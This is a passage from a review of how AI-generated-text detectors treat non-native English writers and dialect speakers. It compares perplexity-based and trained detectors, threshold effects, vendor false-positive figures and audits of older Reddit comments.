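The first three measure predictability alone, and all of them penalize formal writing. Fast-DetectGPT instead scores informal writing as more machine-like. In a second test, Smirnov blended the two kinds of score, and as the share of the corrected one increased, the chance fell steadily from .78 to .51. This is good evidence that the missing denominator causes the bias in scores that measure predictability alone. The correction has a drawback, though. At a matched false positive rate, Binoculars caught 15.9% of synthetic text from unfamiliar models, while a classifier built on a trained detector caught 96.6%.

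Even the ideal ratio can count a small group's common phrases as evidence of a machine, because its denominator is an average over all human text, and the smaller the group, the less it affects that average. Suppose learners write 2% of all human text, and a certain phrase appears 10 times in a million in their writing, 0.5 times in a million in other people's and 4 times in a million in a model's. The average for all people is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.69, so the ratio is 4/0.69, or about 5.8. The phrase counts as evidence of a machine even though learners use it two and a half times as often as the model does.

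### Trained classifiers

Other detectors are language models fine-tuned (trained further) to separate labeled human and synthetic texts, without an explicit formula for predictability. Drayson and colleagues built their filter this way, using ModernBERT. Such a classifier can use any pattern that distinguishes the two groups, including accidental ones.

Al Ali and colleagues trained a Czech classifier on the newspapers, magazines and books mentioned above, together with GPT-4o's imitations. Its false positive rate was 0.3% on new human texts from the same sources, but 66.2% on thesis abstracts. On essays by Czech schoolchildren, the rate was 28.4%. The team noticed that these essays contained non-breaking spaces, invisible characters that keep two words on one line. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate rose to 57.6%. Non-breaking spaces appeared nowhere in the training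 data, and the team suspects that the classifier had learned a general rule that rare tokens indicate a human writer.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran all three families of detectors on the same 104,752 manuscripts. Non-native writers had sent these between 2018 and 2022 to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. Nearly all the manuscripts predate ChatGPT, so any flag is almost certainly a mistake.

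| Detector | Family | Manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four detectors, including log-rank | Predictability alone | 99.8% to 100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Corrected | 25.2% |
| Binoculars | Corrected | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa | Trained | 93.1% |
| RADAR | Trained | 88.3% |
| MAGE | Trained | 16.7% |

The order of the error rates fits the likelihood-ratio argument, but their sizes are not very reliable. Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's output to between 0 and 1 and flagged any text that scored .5 or higher, which may be a very poor threshold for some detectors. They also included no synthetic texts, so a detector that never flags anything would have matched Binoculars' perfect result. The spread among the trained classifiers is more informative because it shows how much results vary between detectors of the same family.

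### Why learners and dialect speakers might be flagged

One hypothesis is that detectors flag learners' writing because a limited vocabulary makes it predictable. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, after testing seven detectors on essays Chinese students wrote for the TOEFL, an English exam. The essays that all seven flagged were more predictable (had lower perplexity) than the rest, and the detectors flagged far fewer essays after the team rewrote them with richer vocabulary. The team found a similar pattern in the polished writing of 1,574 accepted machine-learning conference papers, submitted two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity than the others.

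The rival hypothesis is that errors make a text look human, because a misspelled word or a wrong ending is hard to predict. Al Ali and colleagues found that learners' writing is more predictable in some ways and less predictable in others, and that the balance depends on the language. The table gives average log-perplexities, where higher values mean less predictable text.

| | Non-native writers | Native writers |
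|---|---|---|
| English (TOEFL essays; US eighth-graders' essays) | 2.50 | 2.99 |
| Czech, learners and schoolchildren | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech, proficient learners and pupils aged 16 to 18 | 2.97 | 2.85 |

Czech has many more word endings to get wrong than English, which probably explains why its learners write less predictably than native writers. The last row covers only 29 essays per group, so the difference there could be chance. The English comparison sets exam candidates against 13- and 14-year-olds, whose unpolished prose may be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to their first language. Learners' Czech also became more predictable as they improved. If English works the same way, a detector based on predictability would mistake advanced learners' writing for machine text more often than beginners' writing.

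For dialect speakers, the second hypothesis has more support. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared matched prompts in African American English and standard American English. In 93% of the pairs, the models were less certain of the next token in the African American English version. The difference persisted when Yang made the models read character by character, so it does not come only from how software splits dialect words into tokens. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports higher perplexity on the African American English prompts for three other models. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on DeepMind's model Gopher, found higher perplexity on tweets associated with African American English than on tweets associated with white Americans at every model size.

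A detector that measures only predictability should therefore tend to pass African American English as human. The effect on corrected scores is harder to predict. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the model's uncertainty, which Yang found to be higher for the dialect. Using the dialect therefore helps a writer pass as human only if the actual words are even more surprising than the model's uncertainty would suggest.

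Trained classifiers may respond to the dialect itself. For all nine models Yang tested, a simple program could use the model's internal numbers to identify which of the two varieties a text was in, with at least 99% accuracy. A classifier built on such a model could learn to associate dialect with human writing if dialect appeared only in its human examples. If those examples were all edited prose, the classifier might instead label dialect as machine-written, as the Czech classifier did with thesis abstracts.

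### Typicality inside a trained detector

Smirnov argues that trained classifiers are more similar to perplexity scores than they seem. On this account, a language model already represents how predictable a text is, a signal Smirnov calls typicality, and training it as a detector mostly amplifies that signal.

The main experiments used ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three models that turn a text into a long list of numbers. Smirnov took versions that had not been trained for detection and averaged their lists separately for a set of synthetic texts and a set of human answers from HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The axis is the line from the human average to the synthetic one, and a text's position along it measures how much the text resembles typical machine output.

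A simple classifier on top of the untrained ELECTRA reached an AUC of .752 on text from unfamiliar models, compared with .831 for the fully trained detector. Since chance is .5, the untrained version accounted for 76% of the detector's advantage over chance. What training added worked well on familiar models but poorly on new ones. When Smirnov compared only human and synthetic texts with the same typicality, the trained detector's AUC on unfamiliar models dropped from .85 to .58. Matching the texts on perplexity, as measured by a separate language model, hardly changed the AUC. So the detector relies on something related to perplexity but distinct from it.

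Two further experiments changed how typical a text was without changing its author. The first raised the language model's temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. Of 100 synthetic texts the detector had caught, 86 now passed as human. The average score, where higher means more likely to be machine-written, fell from .92 at low temperature to .07 at high temperature. The median formal essay by a native English-speaking student scored .995, higher than the synthetic texts' average even at low temperature.

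In the second experiment, correcting the grammar in essays by non-native writers raised the essays' AI scores by .15 to .21, about three times the effect on writing that was already fluent. Correcting *New York Times* articles that had almost no errors did not change their scores, so editing as such was not the cause. This supports the hypothesis that learners' errors make detectors less likely to flag their writing, but only up to a point, because detectors also flagged heavily garbled text.

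Other detectors respond differently to correction. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on learners' essays from an online forum, before and after grammar correction, and it classified 99.67% correctly both times. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after professional editing. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. MAGE's scores fell furthest for the most heavily edited manuscripts. Professional editors change much more than grammar, so this doesn't directly contradict Smirnov's result. But it makes it risky to assume that every trained classifier is more likely to label text as human when it contains mistakes.

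### Whose writing Smirnov's detectors flagged

If typicality drives the score, the people most at risk are those who write like the average of a great deal of edited text. At matched length, between 74% and 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 was more predictable than the median text by a professional writer. To compare groups, Smirnov set the ELECTRA detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of synthetic text similar to its training data:

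| Human writing | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Formal essays by native English-speaking students | 8.0% |
| Scientific papers | 7.1% |
| *New York Times* articles | 0.8% |
| Reddit answers | 0.5% |
| Exam essays by non-native writers | about 0.1% |
| African American English | about 0.1% |
| Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) | about 0.1% |

Smirnov concludes that the harm falls on formal prose rather than on nonstandard English, and at this threshold that is clearly right. But the African American English samples come from CORAAL, a collection of transcribed interviews, and transcribed speech may be easier to tell from machine prose than a blog post in the same dialect would be.

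The false positive rate depends heavily on the threshold. These are the rates for the formal student essays alone, again with ELECTRA. They come from more than one training run, so small differences mean little.

| How the user sets the threshold | Student essays flagged |
|---|---|
| Leave it at the default | 70% |
| Allow 1% false positives on reference human texts | 40% |
| Catch 90% of synthetic text from familiar models | 5.5% |
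| Catch 90% of synthetic text from unfamiliar models | 68% |

Synthetic text from models the detector was trained on scores so close to the maximum that an extremely high threshold still catches most of it. Few human-written essays score that high. Text from unfamiliar models scores lower, so catching it requires a lower threshold, which also flags more of the essays. A developer filtering a web crawl usually faces this problem because the synthetic pages come from many models, some newer than the detector.

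In that setting, non-native writers are no longer safe from false flags either. The ELECTRA detector flagged 46% of their exam essays when set to catch 90% of synthetic text from unfamiliar models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which Smirnov had trained with fairness in mind, flagged at most 13%, and their AUC for telling the essays from unfamiliar synthetic text was .95 to .99. So non-native writing can be separated from synthetic text, but whether a filter does this depends on which model its developer picked. Even a 13% rate would delete about one in eight learners' essays. A default threshold can also be badly misleading, as with Hinglish, where the detector flagged 46.5% of the text at the default threshold and none at the stricter one.

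Smirnov describes typicality as the dominant influence on the detectors, but not the only one. A crude classifier that only counted short strings of letters, without measuring perplexity, also flagged 90% of *New York Times* articles at its own threshold, so formal prose can look synthetic for reasons other than typicality. Smirnov also notes that the sizes of the effects depend on the training recipe and on the generation of models that wrote the synthetic text. The untrained axis could not tell text written by 2025 commercial models from *New York Times* articles at all.

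The axis from human to machine prose may partly measure formality, because the HC3 answers at its human end are informal. Smirnov tested this by varying temperature and formality separately, and typicality had between 2.6 and 8.6 times the effect of formality in three detectors. This reduces the concern, although the test used only 102 texts.

### Newer detectors

Smirnov makes a broader claim, which is harder to accept, that the fault lies in AI-text detection itself and will not fade as models improve. The evidence is that none of 56 publicly available detectors was both fair to formal writers and good at catching text from unfamiliar models, and that a series of attempts to remove the bias failed.

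*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) tested detectors on 24 public collections that include student essays, news and academic writing. Pangram 4.1, a trained detector, caught 97% of fully synthetic texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the team simply asked who had written each text, also caught 97% and flagged one of the human texts. Pangram flagged nobody in this varied sample, so it cannot have been singling out the formal writers in it.

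One member of the team works for Pangram, and the detectors may have been trained on some of these public texts. But accuracy fell by at most 3.4% on 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data. The detectors in those experiments do seem to have the bias that Smirnov describes, but the best current ones seem largely free of it, at least for the kinds of writing in these collections.

Such detectors are still too expensive for most developers. Desai and colleagues give a price of $27 per 1,000 documents for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. At that price, scoring the partly filtered *Olmo 3* collection would cost about $1 billion. A developer is more likely to use a small trained classifier like Drayson and colleagues' ModernBERT. ELECTRA, with 110 million parameters, is similar in size.

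## How often are non-native writers flagged?

Smirnov's ELECTRA detector flagged about 0.1% of non-native writers' exam essays at one threshold and 46% at another. Results from other studies vary just as widely. One of the earliest studies reported a rate of 61%. Hao (2026) writes in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that this result led to calls for a ban on detectors, and considers those calls an overreaction to a small dataset.

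### The 61% figure

In March 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven public online detectors, including Originality.AI, Sapling, ZeroGPT and GPTZero, on two sets of essays written by people. The first was 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum, dating from 2020 or earlier. The second was 88 essays by US eighth-graders, from a public collection meant for testing automatic grading software.

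On average, the seven detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the eighth-graders' essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, so a filter that deleted every text flagged by any of them would have kept two. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, so even a filter that required all seven to agree would have deleted a fifth of them.

The team then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and to simplify the words in the eighth-graders' essays as if a non-native speaker had written them.

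| Essays | Flagged as written | Flagged after ChatGPT changed the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.22% | 11.77% (richer words) |
| US eighth grade | 5.19% | 56.65% (simpler words) |

The TOEFL result is the more convincing of the two. The detectors flagged far fewer of those essays after ChatGPT reworded them, even though the rewording should have made them look more machine-written. The simplified eighth-grade essays were also partly written by ChatGPT, so some of the flags on them may have been correct.

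Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, but the gap is too wide for chance to be a plausible explanation. The bigger problem is that the exam candidates and eighth-graders differ in much besides their first language, and their essays came from different sources and were written for different tasks. The roughness of eighth-grade prose cannot be the whole explanation, because the team also reports an error rate near zero on 70 US college admission essays. But the task differs in that comparison too, since an admission essay tells a personal story and a TOEFL essay argues a set question under a time limit.

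Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the team warned that newer ones might behave differently. The study is good evidence that the services of early 2023 wrongly flagged most of these 91 essays, but weaker evidence that the writers' first language was the reason. We can't use it to estimate the error rate of a detector a developer would use today.

### Learners and their classmates

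A fairer comparison would take writers of similar age who had done similar tasks. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, came closer to this with 41,743 persuasive essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12. Schools had classed the writers of 10,664 of them as English learners. The team ran 16 publicly available detectors and compared the results by learner status, gender, race and family income. (Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, also found consistent disparities between groups of writers, using four open detectors.)

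Twelve of the 16 detectors gave learners' essays a higher average score than other pupils' essays, and four gave them a lower one. Among the twelve, the gap was small for nine, at most .047, and between .135 and .180 for the other three. These are differences in average score, not in false positive rates.

The team also tested how well each detector could tell pupils' essays from synthetic ones on similar topics. The detectors with the largest gaps turned out to be poor at their job:

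| Detector | AUC | How much higher learners scored |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | .994 | .001 |
| Glimpse | .948 | .047 |
| Binoculars | .907 | .010 |
| BiScope (version trained on essays) | .805 | .016 |
| Ghostbuster | .667 | .143 |
| DeTeCtive (version trained on MAGE) | .477 | .180 |
| Zippy | .262 | .135 |

The DeTeCtive version did no better than chance. Zippy, which measures how well a text compresses, usually ranked the human essays as more machine-like than the synthetic ones. Across all 16 detectors, Stowe and colleagues found that the results of better-performing detectors tended to depend less on who had written the essay (a correlation of −.49). Developers who first check whether a detector works on the kind of text they plan to filter will therefore tend to reject some of the most biased ones.

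The team then fitted a regression that predicted each detector's errors from the four attributes and the essay's length and perplexity. They counted an attribute as meaningful if its effect was statistically significant and it accounted for at least 5% of the regression's predictive power. Learner status met both conditions for Ghostbuster, Zippy, and the versions of BiScope and DeTeCtive in the table, and learners fared worse with all four.

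This test may understate the problem for detectors that rely on predictability. If a detector flags learners because their writing is predictable, adjusting for perplexity removes part of the effect the regression is supposed to measure. The raw gaps avoid this problem, but differences between essay collections may account for some of their size, because at least four in ten of the learners' essays came from ELLIPSE, which contains no native writers.

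Seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than the rest of the pupils, while only one did so for White learners. Sample size may explain part of this difference, since there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners but only 1,221 by White learners, and a gap of a given size is harder to establish with fewer essays. Most detectors were also more likely to flag pupils of Asian or Pacific Islander origin, which could reflect the languages spoken at home, though the data do not show which languages those were.

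Three expert readers who judged a sample of essays showed no significant bias against any group. But they were right only 45% to 53% of the time, so a developer could not rely on readers like them to recover essays that a detector wrongly flagged.

### Higher accuracy on learners

Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They used 5,138 essays from ICNALE, a collection of writing by Asian learners of English that also includes some native speakers. Each of the 2,569 writers had written one essay on whether restaurants should ban smoking and one on whether students should have part-time jobs. For each essay, Li and Wan had 12 language models write a counterpart while imitating a person of the same sex, field of study, proficiency and language background. They set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 5%.

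The writer's proficiency had a statistically significant effect on every detector's accuracy. Some detectors were more accurate on learners than on native speakers. The averages below are adjusted for the writers' other attributes. The first column covers countries such as Japan and China, where people learn English as a foreign language, and the second covers places where it is an established second language.

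| Detector | Foreign language | Second language | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | .948 | .934 | .898 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | .896 | .894 | .875 |
| GLTR | .837 | .835 | .718 |
| RADAR | .689 | .667 | .669 |

The accuracy figures do not show that Binoculars wrongly flags native speakers more often than learners, because they combine results for human and synthetic texts, with 12 synthetic texts for every human one. A detector that flagged every text would score .923. Binoculars scored .948 for learners, so it misclassified about one text in 19. Its false positive rate for learners could be anywhere from zero, if none of those errors fell on human essays, to 67%, if all of them did.

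The 5% target does not answer the question either. If Li and Wan set the thresholds on these same essays, the learners' false positive rate must be near 5%, because learners wrote 97% of them. That rate would not show how often the detectors flag learners when the thresholds are set on other people's writing. The table mostly measures how easily detectors catch a language model imitating a learner, compared with one imitating a native speaker.

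The native group is also very small, with 73 people who wrote 146 essays in total. The study does show that a detector's performance varies with proficiency, even among people answering the same question, but developers can't use it to estimate how much learner writing a filter would delete.

### Detectors that have seen learners' writing

Some of the lowest false positive rates come from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected 10,000 GRE essays by test takers and 10,000 written by ChatGPT for the same 50 questions. They trained detectors on linguistic measurements from ETS's grading software and on perplexity under GPT-2. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) reports that their best detector was right almost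 100% of the time on new essays and showed no bias against non-native speakers.

This detector used GPT-2 perplexity, the same signal that Liang and colleagues blamed for the bias, but its training examples of human writing came from the population whose essays it would later classify. If those examples include candidates with a limited vocabulary, the detector can learn not to treat low perplexity alone as a sign of machine writing. Hao, who worked on both studies of GRE essays that ETS published in 2024, cautiously concludes that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. The results do not show that detectors in general are fair to them.

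Zu and colleagues give actual false positive rates for a similar design. They used 5,745 essays from a standardized test of English proficiency, in which candidates had ten minutes to write at least 100 words. The team trained one type of detector on eleven measurements, such as grammatical errors, word length and perplexity, and another by fine-tuning RoBERTa. They varied which model had written the synthetic examples, and then tried each detector on 1,000 new human essays:

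| Synthetic essays used in training | Human essays flagged, eleven measurements | Human essays flagged, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Both | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Average of the two separate detectors | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Most people who take an English proficiency test are non-native writers, so these rates approximate the false positive rate for that group. They are low even though the essays were very short, which usually makes detection harder. The experiment had no native comparison group, so it cannot show whether non-native writers were flagged more often than native writers.

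The RoBERTa result also shows how much the training examples matter. Another RoBERTa detector flagged over nine in ten manuscripts by non-native writers in Park and colleagues' study, and Al Ali and colleagues' Czech classifier, trained on professional prose, flagged more than a quarter of schoolchildren's essays. These studies differ in genre, threshold and language, so they are only loosely comparable, but a detector's false positive rate seems to depend less on the type of network than on whether the human-written training examples included writing like the text being tested.

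ETS's detectors were much worse at catching essays from language models they weren't trained on. The RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-3.5 missed 8.4% of GPT-4's essays, and the one trained on GPT-4 missed 19.2% of GPT-3.5's. The detectors that used the eleven measurements missed 52.2% and 37.0%, respectively. Hao extended the test to newer models, training a detector on GRE essays from each one. Detectors trained on GPT-4 and its close relatives generally did poorly on essays by GPT-5 and o4-mini, while a detector trained on essays from every model did well on all of them.

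An exam is also about the easiest setting for a detector, because the questions are fixed and the examiners have thousands of essays they know candidates wrote themselves in a test center. Hao considers detection in open settings an unsolved problem, and a web crawl is as open as a setting can be. A corpus builder could copy the method by training a detector on learners' writing from before ChatGPT. But someone who runs ETS's kind of detector on recipes, product reviews and forum posts has no reason to expect ETS's error rates.

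### Commercial detectors

The gap between commercial and open detectors is now very wide. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages from six everyday genres. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026), they found that open detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for synthetic. When they capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still catch synthetic text.

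A low overall rate like this may not hold for learners. A rate of at most 0.5% allows up to nine errors in 1,992 passages, and if all nine were in a group of 40 passages by non-native writers, the rate for that group would be 22.5%. Nothing suggests that this happened in the audit, but only a count of errors on learners' texts can rule it out. For current detectors, most of those figures come from the vendors.

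GPTZero published its latest results in November 2026. Version 5.0 of its detector flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays that Liang and colleagues had used. Nor did it flag any of 10,402 US school essays, 914 of them by English learners, or any of 13,461 texts of at least 300 words by non-native writers in five collections. GPTZero also compares its rates with those that two competitors had published for the same three learner collections, again for texts of 300 words or more:

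| Detector and date of the figures | Non-native writers flagged | Native writers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, October 2023 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Pangram, May 2026 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| GPTZero, November 2026 | 0 of 5,527 | 0 of 4,097 |

All seven services in the 2023 study, including GPTZero, flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, so GPTZero flagged at least 18. Three years later it flagged none. The essays have not changed, so the improvement must come from the detector or its settings. But the essays and the criticism have been public since 2023, so any vendor would have had the means and a strong reason to fix this particular failure.

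A detector that makes no mistakes on *n* texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. That limit is 3.3% for the 91 essays, 0.33% for the 914 school essays by learners, and about 0.02% for the 13,461 longer texts. These limits apply only to texts of the same kind. GPTZero says that it did not train on the school essays in its test, but if it trained on others from the same collection, its detector had the same advantage as those at ETS.

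Turnitin, whose detector is widely used in schools and universities, found no significant bias against non-native writers in its own evaluation, but only for submissions that met its 300-word minimum. It notes that detectors need longer samples to keep false positives down. The minimum matters more to a corpus builder than to a teacher, because much of what learners write online is shorter, including most comments and forum replies. Vendors' false-positive rates for essays do not cover a filter that scores these shorter texts, because the vendors did not test their detectors under those conditions.

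Independent tests of the newest detectors rarely report results for English learners separately. Desai and colleagues' test comes closest to independent support. It included student essays, and Pangram 4.1 flagged no human writing as AI. But one member of the team is from Pangram, and the test reports only an overall rate, with no separate figure for learners. Stowe and colleagues broke their results down by group, but they tested publicly available detectors, which are generally older and weaker than commercial ones.

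### Why the estimates differ

The change in GPTZero's results shows that studies disagree partly because they tested different generations of detectors. That can't be the only reason, because studies of similar age that used the same detectors also disagree.

Much of the rest comes from thresholds. Li and Wan reproduce false positive rates from RAID, a large collection of texts for testing detectors, at several thresholds. These are for human writing in general, not for learners:

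| Detector | Threshold .5 | Threshold .75 | Threshold .95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| RADAR | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GLTR, a simple detector based on how likely each word is, can flag almost everyone or almost no one, depending on the threshold. A study that ran it at a threshold of .5 on learners' essays alone would report a very high false positive rate, but so would a study of native speakers.

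Park and colleagues used a threshold of .5, and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of their non-native writers' manuscripts, hardly more than the 23.2% in this table. If both studies put the detector's scores on the same scale, most of the 25.2% is due to a poor threshold, not the writers' first language. RADAR flagged 88.3% of the manuscripts but only 3.5% of the general human text, a difference too large for the threshold to explain. Something about the manuscripts must have triggered RADAR, perhaps their writers' language background or just their scientific style.

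"Non-native writer" is a broad category that includes both a beginner who makes an error in every line and a scientist who has published in English for 30 years. In Li and Wan's results, the accuracy of one RoBERTa detector fell from .748 for the least proficient learners to .705 for the most proficient, while that of DetectGPT, an older relative of Fast-DetectGPT, rose from .794 to .829. Most of the texts behind these averages are synthetic, so the averages cannot show which learners a detector would wrongly flag. But they suggest that a result for one level of proficiency may not hold for another, and that the trend across levels may reverse with a different detector.

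The circumstances in which people write may also affect detection. TOEFL candidates answer a set question within a time limit, and many have practiced a standard structure and stock phrases. A detector may flag their essays more because of that routine than because of their first language. Kirichenko examined this possibility in Russian by having four language models write articles for the same 45 tasks under three kinds of instructions: a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a brief to avoid typical features of machine writing. Because each model wrote for the same tasks under all three briefs, any change in score between briefs had to come from the instructions or from chance.

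Kirichenko scored the articles with an index of stylistic features, a trained classifier, a perplexity-based measure and a language model acting as judge. The strict editorial brief raised the index's score for machine-like style by 3.3 points out of 100 and the classifier's estimated probability of machine authorship by 5 percentage points. The perplexity-based measure did not clearly change, and the judge's score rose slightly, but not significantly. Under a brief to avoid machine-like features, the judge's score moved toward machine while the other three moved toward human.

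These articles were all synthetic, so the experiment does not show that strict instructions cause false positives on human writing. Kirichenko's 803 human texts, all published before 2022, give some indirect evidence. The study tested the classifier on 18 splits of the data, and the median false positive rate was 6.6% for scientific prose, 3.4% for translations and 1.3% for news. When the training data contained no search-engine marketing pages, the rate rose to 31% for all the human texts in the test and to 52% for the scientific ones. Genre and source overlap too much in this collection to separate their effects, but together they can change a false positive rate by more than most of the gaps between learners and their classmates.

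Kirichenko found another problem with how researchers assemble such collections. A program given only a text's source could rank synthetic texts above human ones perfectly, because no source contained both. At its fixed threshold, the same program flagged every human text from a new source. The comparison in the 2023 study has a similar weakness, since every non-native essay came from one website and every eighth-grade essay from one American collection. Differences between those sources, such as topic or formatting, could have contributed to the gap.

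Formatting can change a detector's result even when the words stay the same. In one of Kirichenko's tests, removing the bold markers from a synthetic article left every character of its text unchanged. But the program that prepared the text had used those markers to recognize headings, so the classifier received different measurements. Its estimated probability that the article was synthetic fell from at least .97 to at most .23. A developer who strips formatting from web pages before running a detector could change the results in the same way, for learners and everyone else.

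### What rate could a corpus builder assume?

A corpus builder could defend an estimate that current commercial detectors wrongly flag less than 1% of non-native writers' essays of at least 300 words. The estimate rests mainly on vendors' figures, but the samples are large, two competing companies report almost the same result, and Desai and colleagues' test also supports it. The 61% figure no longer describes these detectors.

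Few developers could afford to run those detectors on a whole web crawl, and no single published rate applies to the small open detectors they are more likely to use. At ETS, RoBERTa detectors trained on essays from the same English test flagged 0.1% to 0.9% of new ones. Smirnov set small detectors to catch text from unfamiliar models, as a web filter must, and two of them flagged up to 13% of non-native exam essays while a third flagged 46%. Developers who use a small detector without testing it themselves should allow for similar losses among learners' texts, because their conditions are closer to Smirnov's than to ETS's.

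A small test can narrow the range. If a filter flagged none of 300 texts known to be by learners, the developer could be fairly confident that the true rate for such texts was below 1%. If it flagged 30, the rate would probably be between about 7% and 14%. The 300 texts should resemble the texts the filter will be used on, such as posts, comments and web pages of all lengths from before ChatGPT. Almost all the evidence on non-native writers so far comes from exams, school essays and scientific manuscripts.

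## Are speakers of nonstandard dialects flagged more often?

Studies of non-native writers mostly use essays by people whose language background is on record. Dialect researchers have had to use less suitable material, such as forum comments, tweets labeled by a program, and interview transcripts. Theory also gives no clear prediction of whether detectors flag dialect more often, because one kind of detector can classify it as human and another as synthetic.

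### Reddit comments from 2019

In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019. Hardly anyone was posting machine-written comments that year, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, so almost every flag must be an error. The team kept only comments of more than 50 tokens because the detectors did even worse on shorter ones. They compared r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a large forum built around tweets by Black users, with two political forums.

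RAIDAR has a language model rewrite the text and counts the changes, on the theory that models make fewer changes to model-written text. Ghostbuster collects word probabilities from several weak language models and passes them to a simple classifier. The table gives the share of 2019 comments that each of the four detectors flagged, with 95% margins of error.

| Detector | r/BlackPeopleTwitter | r/Democrat | r/Republicans |
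|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 72.92% ± 3.76 | 62.46% ± 3.92 | 40.00% ± 4.18 |
| Binoculars | 21.42% ± 3.83 | 15.20% ± 3.04 | 14.60% ± 2.91 |
| RAIDAR | 8.66% ± 2.41 | 17.90% ± 3.38 | 11.20% ± 2.90 |
| Ghostbuster | 12.50% ± 2.77 | 13.34% ± 2.93 | 18.12% ± 3.29 |

RADAR and Binoculars flagged posts from r/BlackPeopleTwitter more often than posts from either political forum. RAIDAR flagged them about half as often as posts from r/Democrat, and Ghostbuster flagged them less often than posts from r/Republicans. The differences between r/BlackPeopleTwitter and r/Republicans under RAIDAR, and between r/BlackPeopleTwitter and r/Democrat under Ghostbuster, are within the margin of error. A developer who filtered with Binoculars would therefore delete a larger share of r/BlackPeopleTwitter than of r/Democrat, while one who switched to RAIDAR would delete a smaller share.

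The way the detectors work may explain the reversal. RAIDAR has a language model rewrite each text and treats heavy changes as a sign of a human writer, and the model will probably change much of a comment written in African American English. Binoculars adjusts for the models' uncertainty, so a comment looks synthetic if dialect raises that uncertainty more than it raises the surprise of the actual words. Both explanations fit the table, but the data cannot confirm either because nobody recorded which comments were in dialect.

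The overall flag rate of 21.42% on r/BlackPeopleTwitter does not by itself show whether Binoculars flags African American English more often than standard English, because the forum is only a proxy for the dialect. People of any background can comment on the tweets by Black users posted there, and a speaker of African American English may well write a long comment in standard English. Suppose a fifth of the comments were in dialect. If Binoculars flagged 15% of the others, as it did on the political forums, it would have to flag 47% of the dialect comments to reach the overall rate. But if the forum's subjects or style of joking raised the rate for standard English to 25%, the rate for dialect would be only 7%.

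Such effects can easily be large enough to explain the gap between r/BlackPeopleTwitter and r/Democrat. RADAR's rates for the two political forums differ by twice as much, 22 points, and dialect is not a plausible reason. Dutta and colleagues also examined YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people on the channels of CNN, MSNBC and Fox News. All three detectors with comparable figures had higher rates for these comments than for the channel's comments in general. On CNN's channel, Ghostbuster's rate was 28.2% for these comments and 17.3% overall. The commenters share a topic but not necessarily an identity or a way of speaking.

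Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors may marginalize Black and LGBTQ+ communities. In their ethics statement, they exempt Binoculars and Ghostbuster from this criticism, but that is hard to reconcile with Binoculars' rate for r/BlackPeopleTwitter or Ghostbuster's rate for the LGBTQ+ comments.

Their case against using these detectors on social media at all is much stronger. They trained RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to flag 1% of the human texts in the detectors' original test data, but on Reddit the two flagged 9% to 18%. On all three forums, Binoculars flagged slightly fewer comments from 2024 than from 2019, although some of the 2024 comments must have been synthetic. The margins of error imply samples of roughly 500 comments per forum, enough to show that the error rates are high and differ between forums.

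### Tweets and text messages

Basu and colleagues come closer to testing dialect itself. Their benchmark, BAID, has 208,166 pairs, each containing a human text and its rewrite by a language model (GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7). They sorted the pairs into 41 groups by attributes such as age, politics and dialect. The dialect groups contain tweets in African American English, text messages in Singlish from a Singapore university's collection, and standard American English from a third source. They ran four open detectors at their default thresholds and concluded that the detectors penalize dialect and informal English.

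The team works for Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly. Detectors may flag text that a writing assistant has corrected, so the company has a commercial interest in what people think of detectors. The figures need checking, partly for that reason.

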